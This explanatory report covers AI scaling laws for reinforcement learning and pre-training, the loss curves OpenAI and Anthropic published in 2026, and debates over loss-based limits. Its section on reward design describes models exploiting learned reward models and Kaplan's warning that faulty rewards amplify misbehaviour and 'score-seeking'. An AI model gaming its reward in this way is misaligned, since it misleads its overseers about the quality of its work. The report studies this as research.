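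Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that cost $2 million would cost $2 billion a year later and would no longer be the cheap part of training. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not continue for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-5 and perhaps more than GPT-4.5.

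### A curve for reinforcement learning

A developer about to spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would like a forecast as good as the one for loss. Khatri and colleagues tried to provide one. They found that a power law fitted their results poorly and used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

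For example, a hypothetical model might start at a 20% success rate, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1. It would succeed 24% of the time with a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times C_mid, and just under 60% with a hundred times C_mid. The last tenfold increase in compute would add about three percentage points.

Well past the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), the same form as the pre-training law but with a much larger exponent. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes under a shared ceiling, and the best had a B of about 2. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 99% of the remaining gap, compared with about 21% for the pre-training α of 0.1 used earlier. A run with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore reaches its limit fairly quickly, after which a developer can improve the model only by raising the ceiling.

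Several changes did raise the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it, although both looked worse early in training, so a developer who compares methods only on short runs may choose the wrong one. Model size also mattered a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

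The whole study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most experiments ran for up to 16,000 hours each on the smaller model, and Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe that they call ScaleRL. They tested their forecasts in three ways:

| Run | Hours used for the fit | Hours forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL and its variants, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Longest run, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 |
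| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 |

In each case the later results followed the extended curve closely. The researchers measured success on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another.

This is progress, but the forecasts extend much less far than those for pre-training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with about 10,000 times less compute. Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its first half or first third, which helps a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, success on the held-out problems kept improving after scores on other tests had stopped rising. Khatri and colleagues say the natural next step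 is a law that also covers pre-training compute, model size and the supply of problems.

### What the base model contributes

Shen and colleagues took that step with chess, where a small model can learn something worthwhile and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on worked-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

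Pre-training loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Over the range studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed amount to the success rate. That amount was larger for models with more pre-training, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tokens.

These results fit the comparison of GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI held the loss almost constant and added reinforcement learning, so the loss did not reflect the gain. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but much less of the later training. If the chess results carry over, a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's training would beat o3, as tmychow argued in 2025. It is far from certain that they do, because the chess models had at most a billion parameters and read only chess moves. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter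 model trained on mathematical text, and the versions with more pre-training again started higher and improved faster.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning can't improve a weak model much. The best share for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows, and went from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. This may be part of why developers adopted reinforcement learning late and then increased it so quickly.

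Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training. Some think it only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally, while others think it combines old skills into new ones. Shen and colleagues found some evidence for both views. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the model had rarely tried, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning helped the larger models very little, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

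More pre-training may not always help, however. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction training, the second did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They found that the parameters become more sensitive to change as pre-training goes on, so fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has learned.

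The two findings may well apply to different ranges of tokens per parameter. Shen's mathematics model trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B on about ten times that. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on up to 1,900 tokens per parameter to save on running costs, which is close to the range where Springer and colleagues found problems. A developer that follows the same strategy should test the finished model, since the loss will keep improving whether or not these problems occur.

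### What the reward measures

A curve for reinforcement learning also depends on the reward, which someone has to design. Before the reasoning models, developers mostly trained assistants with a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The assistant then learned to produce answers that this network rated highly. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied what happens when this training goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

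The score from the small reward model kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, as the language model found answers that the small network overrated. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). Quality is therefore highest a little over a third of the way to the point where the whole gain has gone (1/e, or 37%). Larger reward models delayed the decline, and the constants changed smoothly with their size, so this was an early scaling law for a kind of post-training. It described when to stop.

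A program that compares a final answer with the known one can't be exploited in this way, which is one attraction of checkable problems. But most useful work has no such checker. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as something developers can improve by using more compute. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little to learn from. Learned verifiers that score each reasoning step give it more to learn from, but they need compute of their own and bring back the problem that Gao and colleagues described.

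Checkers can also be faulty. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules, and Kaplan warns that a single badly designed reward is enough for heavy training to amplify misbehaviour and "score-seeking". 机器之心 adds that faulty environments contributed to some recently reported incidents of misaligned behaviour. A success rate measured with the same faulty checker would keep rising without revealing the problem.

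Even an accurate score can be hard to extrapolate. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate reliably to larger runs, because a game's points don't track learning smoothly. The researchers therefore compared every pair of trained networks on the same set of games, counted the one with more points as the winner, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network with ten times the training compute of another beats it in about four games in five.

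This law did forecast larger runs from smaller ones. The settings it recommended for a run ten times larger than those used to fit it scored 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings found in a full search, and its forecasts of playing strength stayed accurate up to 100 times the compute. The best model size grew as about the 0.44 power of compute, close to Chinchilla's 0.50. In Craftax, though, the best size shrank over one range as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in which progress on one part of a task interferes with progress on others. They argue from this that scaling laws will not exist for every environment, so one formula may not work for a mixture of thousands of environments.

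### How much more it can give

When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to OpenAI's from o1 to o3, which was more than tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises total compute much more than earlier ones did. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and raises reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row.

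| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | n/a |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises total compute by 9% between the first and second rows, but multiplies it by 5.5 between the third and fourth.

In October 2025 Ord estimated how much each of those tenfold increases improves a model's scores. He started with two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, the school mathematics competition. Using 100 times the compute to answer questions raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about half as much per tenfold increase. A later chart from the launch of o3 showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement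 learning, again about 15 points per tenfold increase.

If ten times the inference compute raises the score by 30 points, then a 15-point gain takes the square root of ten, or about 3.2, times as much. This gives Ord's rule that ten times the reinforcement learning produces about the same gain as three times the compute per answer. He checked the rule against other tests, where o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5.

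Ord then compared this with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times the training compute, which was the increase between whole-numbered GPT models before GPT-5. By his rule, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He thought developers had already made roughly that increase while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. A second such increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Ord expected one more inexpensive tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, after which further gains would be harder to get.

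Epoch AI estimates a larger effect than Ord. By Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning compute improves a model about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.4, whereas Epoch AI considers it at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Part of the difference may be timing, since Epoch AI was describing the first wave of reasoning methods and Ord the rate of improvement after them. Both estimates rest on little data. Ord's came largely from a school mathematics test and from OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the compute axis.

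Ord's slope also assumes a roughly fixed training method and base model. Khatri and colleagues showed that changing the training recipe can raise the performance ceiling by several points without extra compute. Shen and colleagues found that the slope itself gets steeper with more pre-training. The models in Ord's main comparison, o1 and o3, had base models no better than GPT-4o's, so his slope may be too low for reinforcement learning on a stronger base model.

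Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning gives the same gain as tripling the compute per answer. Even at that rate, more reinforcement learning can be worthwhile, as he noted about o3. Suppose a developer has used r units of compute on reinforcement learning and will use S units to serve the model over its lifetime. Ten times the reinforcement learning takes another 9r, once, while tripling the compute per answer takes another 2S over the model's lifetime. Reinforcement learning therefore uses less compute whenever S is more than 4.5 times r. A model like Grok 4, with r equal to pre-training compute, reaches that threshold after processing about 13.5 times as many tokens as it was pre-trained on. With 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 200 trillion, or 200,000 for each of a billion users, which only a very popular product will reach.

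Progress did not slow in the months after Ord's estimate. On the public index, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro's base model had about the same loss as GPT-4's, so better pre-training can't explain a gain of nearly five points in two months. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning or compute per answer the gain required. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 the following April, but OpenAI's pre-training loss had started falling again by then, so the scores no longer isolate what reinforcement learning contributed.

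## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Developers rarely publish the losses of their base models, because rivals can tell from them how good a company's data and training methods are. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He wrote that doing so "took some consideration" because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. On 4 December Kaplan replied with the losses of Anthropic's models back to the first Claude.

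Pachocki and Kaplan were both writing about how to slow AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. The figures also matter to anyone paying for large training runs, because they show how much pre-training has improved from model to model. At OpenAI it hardly improved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, and then it improved very quickly.

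### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The two oldest figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the two newest come from 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Date | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
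|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Nearly all of the fall in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra came in 2026. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a base model about as good as GPT-4's. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 returned to roughly GPT-4.5's level, 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra then lowered it by about 0.115 in roughly seven months, a bigger drop than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

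Over 100 tokens of code, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the correct text about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o does, assuming both models split the code into the same tokens. The factor for GPT-4.5 was 16.

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to OpenAI's thirteen models. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because only a few of the models came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

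METR left the unreleased model out of its fit. That seems right, because OpenAI's chart places released models at their release dates and unreleased ones at the dates of their evaluations. A company usually finishes pre-training a model months before releasing it, so an unreleased model appears earlier on the chart than it would if plotted by release date. Still, the loss gap between the two newest models is large. At its 2022 to 2025 pace, OpenAI would have needed about 16 months to lower its loss by the 0.029 that separates them.

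### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses fell more evenly. According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. The loss then fell to 0.279, where it stayed for three versions of Sonnet, and was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The table shows the models that followed, with their AECI scores. 机器之心 dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September, but Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, dates it to 9 November.

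| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | September or November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 do not show that Anthropic is far ahead, because the companies used different data and units. An older pair of models shows how much that matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o one of about 0.904, yet their AECI scores are within three points of each other.

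Either difference could produce a gap of that size. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model gets a lower loss on it. Loss is also much lower per character than per token. If a token contains four characters, as Llama 3's roughly do in English, 0.904 per token equals 0.23 per character. Anthropic may well count some other way, but the example shows how much the choice of unit can change the loss.

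Only the shapes of the curves remain comparable, meaning how each company's loss falls relative to its own past. Even this comparison is rough, because each curve should flatten as it approaches its floor, and neither company has published an estimate of its floor.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. The speed-up is clearest when the comparison includes this unreleased model, but METR excluded such a model in OpenAI's case. If the comparison stops at Fable 5.2, the rate since April is 0.031 a year with the September date, about one and a half times the earlier pace, and 0.022 a year with the November date, hardly faster than before.

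METR reached a similar view when it updated its analysis after Kaplan's article. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the contrast comes from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat, so even a modest improvement by OpenAI would look like a sharp bend.

### Faster loss, steady scores

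If lower loss makes a model more capable, a sevenfold speed-up in loss should show up in the scores of finished models. METR found no break at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). The MCI is one of a set of tests of skills useful for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these skills as getting harder to measure.

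The AECI shows the same thing for OpenAI. Its best models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. They gained another 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a slower rate, while the loss fell by 0.141.

One possible reason is that the scales differ. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the statistical model behind the index, and nobody has shown that a step from 160 to 170 represents as much new ability as a step from 130 to 140. Real progress might have sped up while the index kept rising in a straight line. This can't be ruled out, but it's unsatisfying because it would explain almost any mismatch between loss and scores.

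Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. One of his objections is that OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers now train much more heavily on code than they did in 2023. A model trained that way would get a much lower loss on OpenAI's test without improving as much at predicting other text. Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it might be.

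Some evidence counts against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. He used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the models' different token vocabularies. Losses on the three mixtures rose and fell together, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the results. Anthropic's curve is a further check because it comes from a different company's data, and it also seems to bend slightly in 2026.

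Neither check settles the matter, because Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's models and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out code. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same thirteen losses measured on ordinary prose. If the February 2026 break were much smaller on prose, Ord would be largely right.

### Unused base models or different use of long answers

If the loss did fall as OpenAI's chart indicates, developers may have better base models than they have learned to use. Post-training takes time to design, and chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggested that a model with more pre-training gains more from each increase in reinforcement learning. In that case, most of the benefit from the 2026 improvement in OpenAI's base models will come later.

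Anthropic's table contains a hint of such a delay. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. It also had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, a later model that scored 3.6 points higher. The August model may have received less post-training, which would fit the idea that a good base model needs further work. But the three models may also differ in size or training text, and a few points on one index are weak evidence.

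Anthropic's best unreleased model had the lowest loss of all, and its AECI of 186.3 was close to what the existing trend implied, though news reports treated it as a leap. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Lifland (2026) notes that the step up from Fable 5.2 is about the same as the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Another user replied that a model keeping the pace of those two releases would have reached 185 by mid-November.

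METR's researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a different answer on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in two skills that matter for benchmarks. The first is predicting the next token, which loss measures. The second is using additional output tokens to improve an answer, for example by checking their work or trying another method. Training can improve the second skill a lot while leaving the base model's loss almost unchanged.

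From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI mostly improved its models' use of long answers, and in 2026 it greatly improved their prediction. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on both reflect both skills. If one skill improved quickly and then the other did, either index could rise steadily even though the loss fell in a single burst.

This explanation fits the known facts well, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving every OpenAI model the same small limit on output tokens, so that long reasoning could not help. If the note is right, scores under that limit should be fairly flat until the models of early 2026 and then jump. In line with this, OpenAI has found that its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as the loss has fallen, according to 机器之心.

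The two accounts lead to different expectations about the next year. If base models are ahead of post-training, scores should rise faster as post-training catches up, even if the loss stops falling. If METR's note is right, scores can stay on trend while only one skill improves, and they would rise faster only if both improved quickly at the same time. Either way, the burst in pre-training has not yet produced the faster rise in scores that an investor might have expected.

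### Two stories about catching up

METR did not explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the public record already explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

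gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more bigger runs, perhaps overlapping. It also had far more chips than it had used for earlier models. gw calls a bigger run the hypothesis that others have to beat, without claiming to know that one happened, and thinks METR was wrong to leave this hypothesis out.

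A scaling law can show whether the story is plausible. If OpenAI had multiplied its pre-training compute by five every year from GPT-4 onwards, in line with the industry's trend, and the exponent is 0.1, each year would have removed about 15% of the reducible loss. With a floor of 0.5, the loss would have fallen smoothly from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.73 in November 2026. OpenAI's released model had a loss of 0.761 and its unreleased one 0.732. On these assumptions, three slow years and one fast one left OpenAI about where steady scaling would have put it.

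The result depends on the assumed floor. With a floor of 0.3, steady scaling would have reached 0.64, and OpenAI would still be behind. With a floor of 0.7, it would have reached only 0.82, and OpenAI would have done much better than the law predicts. The calculation also ignores improvements in method, and the change of token vocabulary after GPT-4 may distort the starting point. The calculation shows only that gw's account is arithmetically possible.

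Anyone investing on the basis of the new curve needs to know whether it reflects catching up or a lasting change. A company that is catching up can improve very fast for a while, but it returns to the ordinary pace once it has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. In that case, extending the rate of 0.156 a year into 2028 would give a loss forecast that is far too low. If something lasting has changed, such as AI systems speeding up the research, the steep line could continue. The losses of the next two or three OpenAI models should help show which explanation is right.

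nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts that began in 2024, gave a similar argument about Anthropic in December 2026. It concerns capability scores and leaves loss aside. The background is a known speed-up in the ECI. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

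nostalgebraist separated the companies and found that the speed-up of 2024 belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate then. They did so in late 2025, and by about the same factor of two. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it was faster afterwards too, and this allowed it to catch up and take the lead.

Many commentators attribute the first break to reinforcement learning and the second to coding agents that help Anthropic's staff build the next model. nostalgebraist questions whether the second needs a separate cause. If AI assistance had sped up research on top of the gains from reinforcement learning, the leading company should be moving at about four times the original pace, but each company has doubled its pace only once. The simplest reading is that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about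 a year after OpenAI did.

Kaplan's losses are compatible with reinforcement learning having sped up the gains in scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.025 a year, much as it had from 2023 to mid-2024. Scores rose faster during that time without a clear speed-up in the fall of loss, as one would expect from reinforcement learning. But two points fourteen months apart could miss large changes in between, and models might have become better at using long answers for other reasons. The timing also doesn't exclude help from coding agents, which could have sped up the work on reinforcement learning itself.

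If both accounts are right, OpenAI gained from reinforcement learning in 2024 and from pre-training in 2026, while Anthropic lowered its loss gradually and gained from reinforcement learning in late 2025. The companies would have made similar improvements in a different order, which is less dramatic than a general acceleration. We still wouldn't know how many more such improvements there are to find.

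### What Pachocki expects from lower loss

Pachocki tracks loss partly for practical reasons. As 机器之心 summarises them, loss condenses a wide range of abilities into one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. It may also serve as a warning of abilities that no one has thought to test.

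According to overfeed.news, he also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that developers should expect "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. gw guesses that the model at 0.76 was GPT-6.2 Astra, or another model with the same base, and that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

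A loss of 0.69 means the model gives the correct token a probability of one half on average. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's released models could go from 0.761 to 0.69 in five or six months, around spring 2027, and an unreleased one might do so earlier. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would take more than three years.

The compute needed is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows the floor. With an exponent of 0.1, going from 0.761 to 0.69 takes about 5 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, about 24 times if it is 0.5, and about 340 times if it is 0.6. If the floor is above 0.69, no amount is enough. The real range should be narrower, because a developer would fit a different exponent for each floor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among four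 problems with his proposal. The others are that companies' losses are hard to compare, that loss is only distantly related to the tests people would act on, and that it does not reflect progress outside pre-training.

Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a different kind of claim from a scaling law. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it had fitted a curve to many smaller models. To predict the abilities that come with a given loss, Pachocki has OpenAI's history, in which each level of loss has appeared only once or twice, and he doesn't name the abilities he expects. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart.

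Yudkowsky is right about the past, and earlier research gives little reason to think that predicting abilities from loss will be easier now. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that some scores rise sharply once loss falls below a threshold, so sudden gains like the one in mathematics are not surprising. But researchers located those thresholds only after models had crossed them. Later work also found that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only if they trained on the same text, and OpenAI has surely changed its training text since 2023.

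It is also unclear how much of the mathematical breakthrough came from the base model and how much from reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra had a better base model than its predecessors and was also trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published results for the same base model without that training, or for a weaker base model with it. The breakthrough may have required a loss of 0.76, or a model with a higher loss might have achieved it with more reinforcement learning.

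overfeed.news reports that Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training, similar to the one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027. Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. Of his expectations, this one matters most to investors. If it comes true, loss could fall a long way without larger training runs, and forecasts based on today's scaling law and next year's chips would be too pessimistic. No fitted curve predicts such advances, so the expectation rests on the judgement of Pachocki, who has seen OpenAI's unpublished research and also has an interest in the company's prospects.

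Raschka takes OpenAI's loss curve as confirmation that pre-training is not plateauing, and for loss he is right. After GPT-4.5, many people thought that pre-training had stopped giving large gains, and OpenAI's own record up to GPT-5.2 would have supported them. The curve is weaker support for buying more chips. OpenAI plotted loss against time and has not published the compute behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from scale and how much from better methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than people had assumed, which points towards better methods.

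### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that loss is a good forecasting tool inside a company. He objects to outsiders using it as a standard for judging or restricting a company, and 机器之心 gives the fullest account of his objections.

The main one is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is not reflected in loss. The estimate used the 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, which had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model. The formula accounted for 90% of the differences in score.

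Based on the date term, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scores 6.9 points higher on average (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (range 35% to 75%) would have continued if the loss had not changed. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

That figure is the best available, but it is for open models, and Ivanov is unsure how well it applies to the leading companies. OpenAI's scores kept rising from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 while its loss hardly changed, which suggests that the share can be much larger. A company under a cap would also put more effort into post-training than one without, so Ivanov's estimate of half is an upper limit on the slowdown.

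Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. If a low loss brought restrictions, companies might drift towards choices that raise the number, without any intention to cheat. He gives several ways to do it:

- ending the learning-rate schedule differently, since loss is higher while the adjustments to the parameters are still large
- adding a second training objective beside next-token prediction
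- using text diffusion, in which a model learns to restore damaged text, so that the usual loss no longer describes what it learned
- leaving the test data in a format that the model seldom saw in training

None of these has to weaken the product after reinforcement learning. Customers never see or pay for a base model's loss. A company that wanted a lower score on an index such as the ECI would have to sell a worse model or misreport its results, and an auditor could catch either more easily.

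Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite if the test data contained even one token with that letter, because the model would give that token a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this at once, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed its vocabulary, or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, for reasons of its own. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and train the model further to bring out any skill the developer had hidden.

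This objection has little force against the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published so far. No limit existed when they trained these models, and a company that wants to impress investors would rather have a low loss than a high one. The objection would matter a great deal for future figures if a limit depended on loss, because a flat curve could then mean that pre-training had stalled, that the company had held back, or that it had changed how it measured loss.

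Kaplan also objects that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models less safe, and cites preliminary results in which Anthropic models built on stronger base models behaved better in the company's alignment tests. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, such as the ECI. Larsen and colleagues accept that loss is an incomplete measure and that companies could manipulate it, but they still think a limit on it would be better than none.

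Both Lorica and Larsen and colleagues also point to the unused training methods that companies would accumulate under a cap as they kept looking for better ones. After a year at the permitted loss, a company might be able to train a far better model in a single run. Its published loss would be accurate but almost useless for predicting its next model.

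## Better Claude models from smaller training runs than expected

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, his co-founder Sam McCandlish, also an author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that people overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took much less. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier, so a leading Claude model may have needed less than three times as much.

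Developers usually hide such figures from competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expected the disclosure to harm Anthropic somewhat but thought the matter too important to keep secret. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, so they could miss some of the strongest models. Since June, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures, and expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them.

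### What the figure covers

The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. It covers single runs for released models, so it leaves out experiments, failed runs and models that Anthropic did not release. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, thinks that the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the models below that figure are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.

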